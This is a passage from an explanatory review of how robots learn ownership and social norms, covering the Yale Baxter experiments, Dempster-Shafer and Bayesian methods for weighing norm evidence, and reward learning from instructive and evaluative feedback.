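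Ideally, the robot would assign probabilities to every combination of rules and owners and update them together. Tan and colleagues said they had no principled way to set prior probabilities for rules, so they used a simpler test. The robot compares its current rules with all the verdicts people have given it. If more than 10% of the verdicts conflict with the rules' predictions, it looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps its current rules and uses the new verdict to update its beliefs about owners.

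If 19 out of 20 verdicts matched its rules, the robot would decide that it had been wrong about who owned the drill, but if only 17 matched, it would look for a new rule. This method is easy to compute, and it seems reasonable for a robot with a good record to trust its rules. But the 10% cutoff for mismatches is a choice, and the paper reports no test of other values.

The test also makes the robot slower to revise its rules as it gains experience. During its first nine verdicts, a single conflict exceeds 10%, which is enough to make it look for a new rule. After 200 verdicts that all matched, it would need 23 conflicting ones in a row. If Ana changed her mind about the common shelf, the robot would spend a long time explaining her objections by changing its beliefs about who owned the things on it. People can also keep an old rule for too long, as the experiments with false hints showed,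 but Ana could expect a colleague to ask why she kept objecting.

### What the simulated tests found

The researchers tested the system in a simulated workspace with 20 coloured blocks and three people. Each person owned five blocks, and the other five belonged to nobody. Blocks with the same owner lay close together. Owners handled their own blocks about once every 10 seconds and anyone else's about once every 1,000 seconds. The blocks' colours were random. Each result is an average over 100 trials.

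The robot had to learn three rules: not to throw away a block that had an owner, not to pick up a block that belonged to the second person, and not to collect a red block. In the first test, it received verdicts on some or all of the blocks, and the researchers measured how well the rules it induced matched the true permissions. It knew the owners for certain in one condition and was only 40% to 80% certain of them in the other.

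Besides accuracy, they reported an F1 score, which combines the share of the robot's prohibitions that were correct with the share of true prohibitions it found. A perfect score is 1, and a robot that forbids nothing scores 0.

| Condition | All verdicts: accuracy (F1) | Half of verdicts: accuracy (F1) | Quarter of verdicts: accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners certain | 99.5% (0.995) | 94.5% (0.875) | 78.7% (0.523) |
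| Owners uncertain | 88.9% (0.840) | 84.2% (0.724) | 76.1% (0.519) |
| Baseline: allow everything | 58.3% (0) | 58.3% (0) | 58.3% (0) |

The middle column is uncertain because Tan and colleagues give the fraction as 75% when they describe the experiment but as 50% in the results. The 50% figure is more likely to be correct, since they also discuss what happened with "at least 50%" of the verdicts.

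The results are good when the robot has plenty of verdicts, even if it is unsure about owners. With only a quarter of the verdicts, the results are less impressive than the baseline suggests. Three quarters of the blocks had owners, so forbidding the robot to throw anything away would be right 75% of the time. Letting it pick up every block would also be right about 75% of the time, as would letting it collect every block. A robot that always used the more common answer for each action would therefore reach 75% accuracy, almost the same as the 76.1% the system achieved with uncertain owners. But that robot's average F1 score would be only about 0.29, so the system was still much better at identifying which blocks it had to leave alone.

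The researchers also read the rules the robot had induced. When it knew for certain who owned each block and had at least half of the verdicts, its rules generally had similar meanings to the true ones. With less information, they often differed considerably, because many rules can fit a few examples. A robot with the wrong rule can still behave correctly with the blocks it knows, so its mistake may appear only when someone adds a new block.

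In a second test, the robot learned the true owners of half the blocks, along with verdicts on them, and then had to infer who owned the rest. It reached an accuracy of 90.4% and an F1 score of 0.757 using only position, colour and handling. The figures were 89.7% and 0.747 when it also induced rules and used them to infer owners, and 89.6% and 0.744 when the researchers gave it the rules from the start.

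Inference from rules therefore didn't improve the robot's predictions, but it didn't do much harm either. The researchers expected no improvement because the robot was told the owner along with each verdict, so the verdict added little information. They say the robot inferred the correct owners in another test, where it received only verdicts, but they omit the figures because, they argue, these follow from implementing Bayes' rule correctly. That reason is weak because a correct implementation doesn't show how accurate the robot was when its own rules were wrong.

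The third test was closest to real use. The robot started without knowing any rules or who owned what. It had to collect every block, or throw every block away, except where a rule forbade it. Whenever it took a forbidden action or held back from an allowed one, it was corrected and, if ownership was relevant, told who owned the block.

| Task | Mistakes in 20 blocks | Mistakes if it allowed everything | Mistakes if it refused everything | Final rule accuracy (F1) | Final ownership accuracy (F1) |
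|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect all | 6.30 | 8.75 | 11.25 | 97.5% (0.937) | 34.4% (0.273) |
| Throw all away | 6.32 | 15 | 5 | 87.7% (0.812) | 82.2% (0.511) |

The paper compares the system only with a robot that allows everything. The column for refusing everything is calculated from the number of blocks that each task allowed, and it makes the second result look less striking. A robot that refused to throw anything away would make only five mistakes, fewer than the system's 6.32, because only five blocks belonged to nobody. But it would fail completely at the task, and a robot that refused everything would also do badly at collecting. The system made about six mistakes on each task without knowing in advance whether to allow or refuse most actions, which is an achievement after only 20 examples.

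Ownership accuracy was low in the collecting task because only the second person's ownership affected what the robot could collect. The robot learned which blocks belonged to that person but had no information about who owned the rest.

The task test also assumed that someone would correct every mistake, as happened in the simulation. If the robot received no correction, it assumed its prediction was right and stored it as a new example. In the workshop, Ana might be too busy planing to notice the robot taking her mallet. The robot would then store her silence as permission and could later use that example to narrow a rule she had stated, or even to reject a new one.

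### What the tests did not measure

None of these tests measured whether instruction and examples work better together than separately. The first used only verdicts, and the researchers state that the third involved no direct instruction of norms. The second included a condition with stated rules, but measured how well the robot identified owners, not how well it followed norms. Tan and colleagues expected a robot that received both kinds of teaching to do even better, and suggested that people could correct a rule the robot had inferred wrongly by stating the right one.

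That expectation is plausible, but it needs a more careful test than adding the true rules to the simulation. A robot that heard all three rules in full would have little left to learn except who owned the blocks. A better test would use an incomplete rule, such as "Don't throw my blocks away" from a person who cares only about the ones in use. Researchers could give one group of robots the incomplete rule, another group some verdicts, and a third group both, then compare their mistakes on new blocks. They could also vary whether the rule came before or after the verdicts. This would show how often the robot narrows the rule to the condition the speaker had in mind, and how often it wrongly discards an instruction because of earlier examples.

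### Three scenes with a real robot

A video demonstration did show the combination on Baxter, a two-armed robot working with blocks on a table. According to Science News' *This robot learned not to mess with other people's stuff*, Tan first played with only the red blocks. Tan then told Baxter to clear the table and, when it reached for a red block, said "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot took this as a rule, a judgment on its action, and a claim of ownership. It predicted that the other red blocks were also Tan's, left them alone, and cleared the rest.

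One remark was enough because Baxter combined it with other information. The claim identified the owner of one block, the blocks' colour and Tan's handling of them suggested who owned the others, and the rule determined how ownership affected the robot's task. If Baxter had learned only to leave the claimed block alone, it would have spared just that one, and the rule alone would not have been enough to identify which of the others were Tan's.

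In the next scene, Brawer asked Baxter to throw away one of Tan's blocks. Baxter answered, "Sorry, I am forbidden to throw it away if it is owned by Xuan," Science News reports. Brawer then claimed that the block was exclusively his and repeated the order, and Baxter threw it away.

The third scene used examples alone. Baxter already knew who owned the blocks. It was told that it could not pick up one of Tan's blocks, was given two more prohibitions on owned blocks, and was then told that it could pick up a block nobody owned. From these four examples, it inferred that it should not pick up anything that had an owner, and it refused to pick up another of Tan's blocks.

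The scenes show that the parts can work together on a physical robot, but not how reliably, because the researchers reported no success rates for the scenes. The blocks were also easy to recognise, and at least in the first scene their colours gave a strong clue to their owners. Matthias Scheutz, who was not involved in the project, told Science News that it was a good "first stab" and that how far the method would scale to realistic settings was an open question.

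### When someone makes a false claim

The researchers presented Brawer's claim to the block as a demonstration that rules can depend on the owner. Tan's rule protected only Tan's things, so it no longer applied once the robot believed the block was Brawer's. But the demonstration also shows how easily someone could get around the rule. The robot had good evidence that the block was Tan's, including Tan's own claim, and it abandoned that belief because Brawer contradicted it.

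The word "exclusively" mattered because if Brawer had said only that the block was his, the robot would have recorded Tan and Brawer as joint owners and Tan's rule would still have applied. The block also appears to be the one Tan had earlier stopped Baxter from throwing away, so the robot should already have had a record that throwing it away was forbidden. The paper does not explain why the new claim overrode that record.

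A robot could treat an ownership claim as evidence instead of as a fact. Suppose it is 99% sure that the block belongs to Tan and gives a 1% chance to Brawer. Suppose also that people in Brawer's position claim their own things nine times in ten and other people's one time in twenty. His claim would then raise the probability that the block is his to

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

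The robot should take Brawer's claim seriously enough to ask Tan, but it shouldn't throw the block away before Tan answers. If the evidence for Tan were weaker, Brawer's claim could be decisive. For example, if the robot started out 90% sure that the block was Tan's, the same calculation would give a probability of about 0.67 that it was Brawer's. Even then, the robot should hesitate before doing something it can't undo, such as throwing the block away.

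This approach needs an estimate of how often people make false claims, which may depend on who is speaking and what they stand to gain. It could also be unfair to honest newcomers. If Ana sells her drill to a new colleague while the robot is charging, the robot will have months of evidence that the drill is Ana's and only the colleague's word that it isn't. The obvious solution is again to ask Ana, if she is still around.

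A robot might use a language model to judge disputes like this, but its judgements may differ from people's. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns That?*, wrote 42 stories in which two to four people or groups had competing claims to something. They asked 108 people in China and 24 language model configurations to divide 100 points among the claimants. On average, the models' answers resembled people's answers about as closely as people's answers resembled each other's.

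In stories where others recognised a later holder as the owner, the models gave that person about 16 more points than in related stories without such recognition, whereas people gave about four points fewer. A robot that relied on these models might therefore accept a false claim from Brawer too easily if a friend backed him up. The stories also differed in other ways, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge for their comparisons in general, so recognition may not explain the whole gap.

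The models also tended to give similar answers where people disagreed. In a story about a couple's shared tent, one group of people split it almost equally between the partners, and another gave it entirely to the partner who had bought it. The models mostly gave the buyer around 70 points, an answer that neither group favoured. Consulting a second model is therefore not a reliable way for a robot to settle such a dispute, because the second model may give the same compromise as the first.

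### What the robot could not represent

The Yale robot learned rules only for its own behaviour. It could not represent "nobody may take Ana's tools" as a norm for everyone in the workshop, so it could not recognise that a visitor was breaking the rule or learn from Ana scolding him. The norms it learned were therefore more like private instructions than shared standards, even when their content was social.

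It also had no rules about time. To handle borrowing, a robot must keep track of who owns a chisel, who has it now, and when it should go back. Recording the borrower as a joint owner would give him too many rights, while recording only the owner would forbid him to use the chisel he had permission to use. Tan and colleagues say at the start of their paper that a robot should distinguish an unowned tool from one that a collaborator has shared temporarily, and at the end they list borrowing among the remaining extensions.

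The work also left out conflicts between norms. Because the robot learned only prohibitions, it could always satisfy its rules by doing nothing, but this is no longer true once a robot also has duties. If Ana's hand planes are getting wet and the robot has a duty to prevent damage, it can't satisfy both that duty and the rule against touching her things. The researchers suggested using existing methods for resolving such conflicts but did not include one.

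### What researchers have built since

Later projects have mostly worked on identifying owners. Tan and colleagues' classifier considered how recently each person had handled an object, which is a poor guide when people lend things. Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Is This?*, tested a simplified version that assigned each object to its most recent user. In a simulated home with three family members and 34 objects, it identified the owner of every object that only one person used, but it was right for only 60% of objects that others sometimes borrowed and 11% of those that several people used equally. The study did not test the whole Yale system, which also considered claims, positions and objections.

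Their own method gives a language model each object's history of use, along with facts about the family, such as who works in an office and who goes to school. The model scores each possible owner, and the robot asks about objects whose owners are still uncertain. The method eventually identified the exact set of owners for 98.8% of objects.

Most of that success came from asking questions. The robot asked an average of 28.4 questions about 34 objects, and without them its accuracy was only 57.4%, slightly below the 58.8% that the most-recent-user rule achieved overall. History and family background each reduced the number of questions by about four or five. Still, 28 questions is a lot to ask a family, and the result suggests that even a capable language model needs to ask people who owns what.

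Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026), in *COOL*, took the opposite approach and had a four-legged robot infer owners without asking anyone. The robot recognises people and objects it has seen before and records what people do with the objects. It treats drinking from a mug as stronger evidence of ownership than standing near it. A language model then classifies each object as having one owner, being shared, or having an unknown owner. The robot also favours watching rooms where it expects to see something informative.

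The system correctly answered about 84% of questions about who owned what in three hours of sitcom footage. When the researchers deliberately mixed up half of the identities, its accuracy fell to 50%. In a real office, the robot found the right object in at least nine out of ten attempts at each of five tasks. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that the system remains uncertain about objects that people borrow, move or handle only briefly, and suggest that it may need to ask or look for name labels. It also has to keep long records of what everyone does, which people may not welcome. It learns only who owns an object, so it could find Ana's chisel but not know whether it was allowed to bring it to someone else.

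Brawer and Scassellati later worked with others on using spoken rules to change a trained robot's behaviour. While the robot was doing a cooking task, a rule could make an action less likely, make it more likely, or replace it with another. The rules left the robot's original training intact, so a person did not have to retrain it to change how it made breakfast.

Tan turned to how people learn norms from each other's behaviour, which the Yale robot could not do. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) told 200 Americans two short stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table and a stranger may ask the diner to return it. In the other, someone drops paper in the street and a stranger may ask them to pick it up. People thought a norm was less likely to exist after someone broke it, and more likely again if the stranger objected.

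The researchers compared these judgements with several Bayesian models, in which an act can result from a norm, a personal wish, or both. For littering, norms in the best model affected people's actions both directly and through their wishes, and the model's predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.93. For the trays, norms in the best model affected actions only through wishes, and the correlation was 0.98. Tan and Ong found the tray results hard to interpret, partly because participants' ratings varied so much. But the results for both stories support the idea that people use one person's reaction to reinterpret what another has done.

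The Yale system had no principled way to assign prior probabilities to rules. Tan returned to that problem in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), written with Oldenburg. The paper treats norms as hypotheses to infer.

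## Norms held with degrees of evidence

The Yale robot could assign a 75% probability to a wallet belonging to Alexis, but it couldn't assign a probability to a rule about her things. Bayesian methods can, but they need a prior probability for each rule. Some researchers have avoided priors by starting with no evidence for each norm and storing a measure of the evidence as it accumulates.

A single probability can also hide how much a robot knows. A robot that has heard nothing about the workshop's drill might put the chance that using it is forbidden at 0.5, and so might a robot that has asked twenty people and heard "forbidden" from half of them. The first robot should ask somebody, while the second already knows that people disagree. An interval can separate the two cases, because the first robot's support for a ban could be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the second's lies close to 0.5.

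### Adding up testimony and silence

The usual way to calculate such intervals is Dempster-Shafer theory. For each piece of evidence, the robot divides a total weight of one among the possible answers. It can also give weight to a set of answers without dividing that weight among them. Weight on the set of all possible answers means "don't know". Olson and Forbus (2021), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, give the example of a child in a restaurant who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor. Nobody objects, so throwing shells is probably not forbidden, but it might be optional or expected. The child can give weight to "optional or expected" as a pair.

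The belief in an answer is the weight that directly supports it, and its plausibility is all the weight that doesn't contradict it. These two numbers are the ends of the interval.

In an example with invented numbers, Ben tells the robot that using the drill is forbidden. Ben is usually right, so the robot gives 0.8 to "forbidden". It gives the other 0.2 to "don't know" rather than "permitted", because if Ben is mistaken the robot has learned nothing. Later the robot sees someone use the drill, and nobody objects. It gives 0.5 to "permitted" and 0.5 to "don't know", since perhaps nobody noticed. To combine the two pieces of evidence, the robot multiplies each weight from Ben's statement by each weight from the unpunished act.

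| | Act: permitted (0.5) | Act: don't know (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ben: forbidden (0.8) | contradiction, 0.4 | forbidden, 0.4 |
| Ben: don't know (0.2) | permitted, 0.1 | don't know, 0.1 |

Dempster's rule of combination discards the contradiction and rescales the remaining 0.6 to add up to one. The result is 0.67 for "forbidden", 0.17 for "permitted" and 0.17 undecided, so the interval for "forbidden" runs from 0.67 to 0.83. Bayes' rule gives a similar answer. If the robot started with even odds and considered Ben's words five times as likely under a ban and the silence twice as likely without one, it would put the probability of a ban at 0.71.

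After a second unpunished act, support for "forbidden" falls to 0.50. After a third, it falls to 0.33, below the 0.58 for "permitted". These values are right only if the three acts are independent pieces of evidence. If everyone who might have objected was at lunch during all three acts, the robot has counted the same absence three times. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, calls the independence requirement perhaps the more fundamental limitation of Dempster's rule, because it is often almost impossible to describe how two people's experiences overlap. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence Turns 40*, replies that Bayesian reasoning depends on the same kind of judgement about independence.

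### What to do with the contradiction

Critics object more often to discarding the contradiction. The standard example, adapted here to the workshop, comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Ben gives 0.9 to "the drill is always off limits" and 0.1 to "it is off limits only on Fridays". Casey gives 0.9 to "anyone may use it" and 0.1 to the Friday rule. Their claims are compatible only if both are right about Fridays, and that combination has a weight of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Rescaling turns 0.01 into 1, so the robot becomes certain of a rule that both people thought unlikely.

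One reply is to change the rule, and *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares several versions on Zadeh's example. Philippe Smets's version leaves the 0.99 as unresolved conflict, and Ronald Yager's moves it to "don't know". With Yager's version, the robot that heard from Ben and saw one unpunished act would have 0.4 for "forbidden", 0.1 for "permitted" and 0.5 undecided, which might prompt it to ask.

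Denœux gives two other replies. The first is that bad results often come from describing the problem badly. The second is that an unreliable source can be discounted by moving some of its weight to "don't know" before combining it with the others. If the robot discounts Ben and Casey by just 10% each, its support for the Friday rule falls from 1 to 0.13. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues, however, that discounting doesn't repair the rule when the conflict remains high, and that there is no principled way to choose the level of conflict at which to stop trusting the result.

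Discounting seems the best of these replies for norms, because a robot should rarely let one person's word rule out an answer completely. Ben and Casey each gave the other's view no weight, so Bayes' rule would also make the Friday rule certain if the robot treated their weights as likelihoods. But discounting doesn't show that Ben and Casey disagree, so the robot should also record the size of the contradiction.

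### Norms that belong to a place

*Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) applied these ideas to norms. In its system, a norm consists of a context, an action, a status (obligatory, forbidden or permitted) and an interval. In a hypothetical example, the obligation to be quiet in a library has an interval of 0.9 to 1, and the ban on talking there has an interval of 0.3 to 0.6. The second interval is wider because the robot has seen less evidence about talking.

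The researchers tied norms to contexts because people seem to do the same, as in a study of everyday scenes described by Malle and colleagues. Permissions varied by scene, and 84% of the actions that people most often named as allowed came up for only one scene. In a follow-up survey, 360 people judged whether actions were permitted, required or forbidden in the scenes. Their yes and no answers about permissions became the learning data.

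The system starts with an interval of 0 to 1 for each norm and updates it after each person's answer:

new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × belief given the new answer

where p₁ and p₂ add up to one. It updates plausibility in the same way. Suppose p₂ is 0.1, a "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0. After one "yes" the interval is 0.10 to 1, and after a "no" it is 0.09 to 0.90.

Unlike Dempster's rule, this method averages the evidence. If two people each give 0.9 to "forbidden", Dempster's rule raises the support to 0.99, because it counts the second answer as further evidence. Averaging moves the interval towards the share of people who say yes, so it estimates how widely a norm is accepted, which is useful when a community is divided. It also doesn't discard contradictions. But with a fixed p₂, older evidence gradually loses weight, so a notice on the wall would influence the robot less as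 it watched more people, even though the notice was still there.

The researchers tested the system on two simulated agents that moved from a library into a boardroom. The first always knew where it was, and the second was unsure near the doorway. In the survey, 42% of people said talking was permitted in the library. The first agent's final interval, 0.27 to 0.64, included that figure, but the second agent's narrower interval, 0.57 to 0.78, did not. The second agent had counted what it saw near the doorway as evidence about both rooms, which gave it more data but made its estimate less accurate. In the workshop, a robot that couldn't tell when Ana had finished work might become confident and wrong about her rules in the same way.

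### A robot that asked at each new place

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, implemented this kind of norm on Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels. They drove it to ten places at Penn State University, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each place, Pepper turned its head to film the room and either guessed what kind of room it was or said that it was new. An experimenter then told it the right answer. Pepper was right about four of the five new kinds of room and four of the five repeat visits.

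Pepper then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about whether it was allowed to perform actions such as talking loudly, listening or walking around, chosen at random from a list of six. The experimenter typed the answers. A single answer made Pepper completely certain, with an interval of 0 to 0 or 1 to 1, and a later answer that disagreed widened the interval. For example, the experimenter said that Pepper was not allowed to talk quietly in the first library but was allowed to in the second, so the interval became 0 to 0.5.

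Six of the 24 combinations of room and action in the published results have these wider intervals. Pepper could ask at most 30 questions, so the other 18 norms must each rest on a single answer, and every time Pepper repeated a question in a second room of the same kind, it got the opposite answer. The experimenter's answers drew on earlier norm studies, so they may not reflect real differences between the rooms, but they give little reason to be certain after one reply. Pepper's interval shows whether answers have disagreed but not how many it has heard, even though showing that number was the main reason for using an interval.

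Ayub and Wagner assumed that people answer correctly. Pepper used its camera only to recognise rooms, so it would have learned nothing from everyone in the library whispering.

### What people do and what they should do

Olson and Forbus built a system that learns norms from English sentences. For each norm, it stores one entry for how often people do something and another for whether they should. "People rarely eat on the bus" changes the first entry, and "You should not eat on the bus" changes the second. Olson and Forbus separate the two because some behavior, such as cheating, is common even though few people would call it permissible.

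The system must interpret each sentence before weighing it. It takes "you can eat on the bus" to mean that eating is optional, on the assumption that a speaker who thought it was required would have used a stronger word. For each sentence, the system then assigns 0.9 to one answer and 0.1 to "don't know", and it uses Dempster's rule to combine these values across sentences.

In the paper's main example, a bus driver says passengers may eat on the bus, two friends say not to, a stranger says passengers should, and a sign says they can. The final interval is 0.47 to 0.48 for "optional" and the same for "impermissible". These intervals are very narrow, although the sources disagree so much that the rule has discarded 99.8% of the combined weight. Support for eating being allowed at all falls from 0.90 after the driver to 0.08 after the second friend, then rises to 0.52 after the sign. The driver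 and the sign count no more than the stranger, though a person would probably trust them more about the rules of the bus.

Olson and Forbus tested the system with 100 sentences that stated norms and 135 that did not. It recognized all 100 norms but mistook four of the other sentences for norms. It then correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. These results show that the system could read simple sentences and remember what they implied, but not that the norms were right, which the researchers say they did not try to test.

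Keeping the two entries apart prevents a robot from concluding that cheating is fine because many people cheat. But it also prevents the robot from using what people do as evidence about what is allowed. Deutchman and colleagues found that people do use this evidence.

### Learning from what people leave alone

In a 2024 paper, Oldenburg and Tan (now Tan Zhi-Xuan) returned to Bayes' rule, using it to infer norms from behavior alone. They simulated an orchard beside a river, where three experienced agents picked apples for reward while following two prohibitions and three obligations. One prohibition forbade taking apples from someone else's land, and one obligation required agents in the role of cleaner to clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps and estimated the probability of each of 68 possible norms.

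The newcomer assumed that everyone wanted apples, so it treated an agent walking past one as evidence of a norm against taking it. In the model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(value). If taking an apple is worth 1 more than leaving it without the norm, and 1 less with the norm, an agent leaves the apple 27% of the time without the norm and 73% with it. Each apple left alone therefore multiplies the odds of the norm by about 2.7, and each apple taken divides them by 2.7. A newcomer that started at 5% would need to see six apples left alone to pass 95%, the level at which the researchers counted a norm as learned.

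The newcomer learned most of the norms within the 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learned habits by trial and error needed millions. It did worst on the farmer's duty to pay a cleaner in apples, and at the end it considered this duty only 40% likely to exist. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay, and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude there was no such duty.

The newcomer also learned many norms that the others were not following. After 300 steps it had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. Some of the extra norms were near-duplicates, such as the cleaning duty with a different dirt level. Others came from coincidence. The cleaner kept the river from getting very dirty, so nobody moved while it was very dirty, and the newcomer inferred that moving then was forbidden. A workshop robot could similarly infer that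 touching a radio is forbidden when people leave it alone only because it is broken.

The newcomer judged each norm as if it were the only one, which kept the calculation manageable. It therefore couldn't infer that one norm already explained what it had seen, making a second unnecessary. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest dividing the problem into smaller parts and then considering the norms together.

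In a further experiment, agents died and new ones replaced them. Prohibitions on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations could disappear even when agents lived for 600. People who respect a prohibition usually do nothing that a robot could notice, but restraint is easy to see in the orchard because everyone always wants apples and newcomers know this. It would be harder to see in a workshop, where few visitors want a chisel as much.

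### A notice that people ignore

None of these studies tested what happens when people's conduct contradicts a stated rule, but a simple example shows how their methods would handle it. A notice forbids people to take Ana's tools. The robot then sees three people take one, and nobody objects. The weights are again invented. Averaging gives the notice a weight of 0.5 and each act a weight of 0.1. The orchard method cannot read notices, so the notice is represented by setting the prior to 0.9.

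| Method | Support for the ban after the notice | Support after three people take tools |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule, with the weights from the drill example | 0.80 to 1 | 0.33 to 0.42 |
| Sarathy and colleagues: averaging | 0.50 to 1 | 0.36 to 0.73 |
| Ayub and Wagner: answers only | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Olson and Forbus: separate entries | 0.90 to 1 | 0.90 to 1 |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan: Bayes' rule | 0.90 | 0.31 |

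The exact figures depend on the weights, but the methods fall into two groups. In three methods, three people ignoring the notice seriously weaken the rule. In the other two, people's behavior has no effect on the rule, no matter how long it continues.

Ana would want neither response. If the three people took her tools in front of her and she didn't mind, the robot should become less confident that the ban covers what they took. If they waited until she had left, its confidence should barely change. If she shouted at them, it should become more confident in the ban. In the orchard method as tested, however, taking something counts against a norm whatever the owner does next, because the agents never punish or scold. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that sanctions could be added, and Olson and Forbus hoped to learn from reactions such as a mother shaking her head at a child who yells in a shop.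 A robot could also record who was present at each observation. Sarathy and colleagues' data format already records each source and its reliability, although their test weighted every source equally.

The missing step of turning words into probabilities looks easier now than in 2017. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan propose that a language model could supply the prior for each norm, or estimate how a sentence should change it. Other researchers have replaced the numbers with text. For example, *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests a language-model agent that keeps a written guess at a group's hidden norm and notes on what it is still unsure about.

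## Learning from teachers who both instruct and evaluate

Ana is planing a board while a robot tidies around her. She says "Leave that there" when it reaches for a chisel, and "Bad" after it carries off her try square. The first remark tells the robot what to do, and the second evaluates something it has already done. Most methods for teaching robots accept only one of these kinds of message.

People who teach robots tend to both instruct and evaluate them. In Chi and Malle's *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. They could instruct the robot or evaluate the actions it proposed, and 89.5% did both, so a robot that could use only evaluations would have missed part of their teaching. Participants changed method according to how difficult the task was, what the robot had just done, and how much it seemed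 to have learned. Chi and Malle's *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (2023) reports that people's emerging trust in the robot also affected the choice.

These researchers use "instructing" to mean telling the robot what to do in a single case, such as "Leave that there", rather than stating a rule such as "Don't take my tools". The robot therefore still has to generalise from the instruction.

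### One reward function, two kinds of message

In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues at Brown University, including Chi and Malle, gave a robot a way to learn from both kinds of teaching. The robot keeps an estimate of the teacher's reward function, R(φ(s); w), where φ(s) is the features of situation s and w is the weights that set each feature's value. It uses this estimate to calculate the long-run value of each act, and chooses higher-valued acts more often. It can also calculate how a small change in any weight would alter the probability of any act.

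When the teacher names the right act, a_f, the robot stores it with the situation in a memory, B. It then adjusts the weights to increase

L(π; w) = ∏ π(a_f | s; w), multiplied over every pair (a_f, s) in B

where π(a_f | s; w) is the probability that the robot would choose that act in that situation. When the teacher instead rates act a with a number f, the robot adjusts the weights to reduce

L(π; w) = −log π(a | s; w) × f

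A positive rating makes the act more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a zero changes nothing. The formulas for instructions and ratings change the same weights, so if the robot's features include whose bench an object is on, "Leave that there" about a chisel and "Bad" about a square can both lower the value of taking things from Ana's bench.

The two messages still have different effects. Suppose the robot currently takes a chisel 60% of the time, slides it aside 30% of the time and leaves it 10% of the time. For simplicity, suppose also that it adjusts its values for the three acts directly, with a rating of −1 and a step size of 1.

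| Act | Before | After "bad" for taking | After "leave it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the chisel | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Slide it aside | 30% | 44% | 28% |
| Leave it | 10% | 12% | 31% |

Both messages make the robot less likely to take the chisel. But "bad" mostly makes the robot more likely to slide the chisel aside, since that was already its second choice, and Ana may dislike that too.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) offers a general way to compare messages. It turns each piece of feedback into one or more inequalities that the weights must satisfy, and measures the remaining ambiguity by the volume of the region of weights that satisfy them all. In the chisel example, "leave it" gives two inequalities, because leaving must be at least as good as taking and at least as good as sliding. If "bad" means that something else would have been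 better, it establishes only that at least one alternative beats taking.

Strong habits widen the gap between the two kinds of message. If the robot took chisels 90% of the time and left them the other 10%, one "bad" would raise the chance of leaving them to 12%, while one "leave it" would raise it to 40%. With only two options, the messages ought to mean the same thing, so this difference comes from the formula. Ana would at least have many more chances to say "bad", because the robot would still usually take the chisels.

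### A grid with forbidden rooms

Hsiung and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 5-by-10 grid. The robot had to reach a cell of the goal colour without entering rooms of a prohibited colour. Colour was the only feature in its reward function, so it had five values to learn. The teachers were programs. After training, the researchers started the robot from each of the 50 cells, counted its violations, and checked whether it reached the goal.

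One programmed teacher rated actions by comparing them with the robot's current habits and considering their long-term consequences. Far-sighted robots, which gave weight to distant rewards, learned to reach the goal from this teacher but often broke the norm, while short-sighted robots rarely broke it but hardly ever reached the goal. Another teacher compared only the latest action with ideal conduct, assumed that the robot would behave ideally afterwards, and added a penalty for any immediate violation. Far-sighted robots taught by this teacher reached the goal and committed few violations.

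The researchers then mixed this second kind of rating with instructions, choosing between them at random at each step. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more rating tended to increase success at reaching the goal. A mixture of 70% instruction and 30% rating offered the best compromise. Hsiung and colleagues conclude that robots benefit most from the combination, but report that the exact proportions had only a modest effect. The result is stronger evidence that the robot can cope with a teacher who switches methods than that switching greatly improves learning.

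A random mixture may also understate the benefit, because people have reasons for switching between instruction and evaluation. If Ana names the right act when the robot doesn't know what to do and rates the robot's choice when it is nearly right, each message arrives when it is most useful. The researchers expect that human teachers might do better than their programs.

In the group's fuller paper, *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), teachers could say which rooms were acceptable instead of judging each move within a room. Robots learned faster and performed better. This teaching is closer to a general rule, but it doesn't use language to change which features the reward function contains. The robot also had an easier problem than Ana's, since it was given only the feature that mattered.

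### What "bad" can mean

The two programmed teachers wanted the same behaviour, but their ratings had different meanings. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, distinguish three things that a rating f of act a in situation s might report:

- how good the immediate result was: f = R(s, a)
- how the act compares with what the robot usually does: f = Q(s, a) − V(s)
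- whether it was the right act: f = 1 if it was, and 0 if not

Q is the long-run value of the act, and V is the average value of the robot's usual conduct in that situation. The advantage is Q minus V.

Suppose Ana values a robot taking her chisel at 0, sliding it aside at 6 and leaving it at 10, and the choice doesn't affect anything that happens later. If the robot slides the chisel aside, her rating depends on what she means by the rating, and may also depend on what the robot has been doing.

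| What Ana's rating reports | If the robot usually takes chisels | If the robot usually leaves them |
|---|---|---|
| The result | 6 | 6 |
| Comparison with the robot's habits | 6 | −4 |
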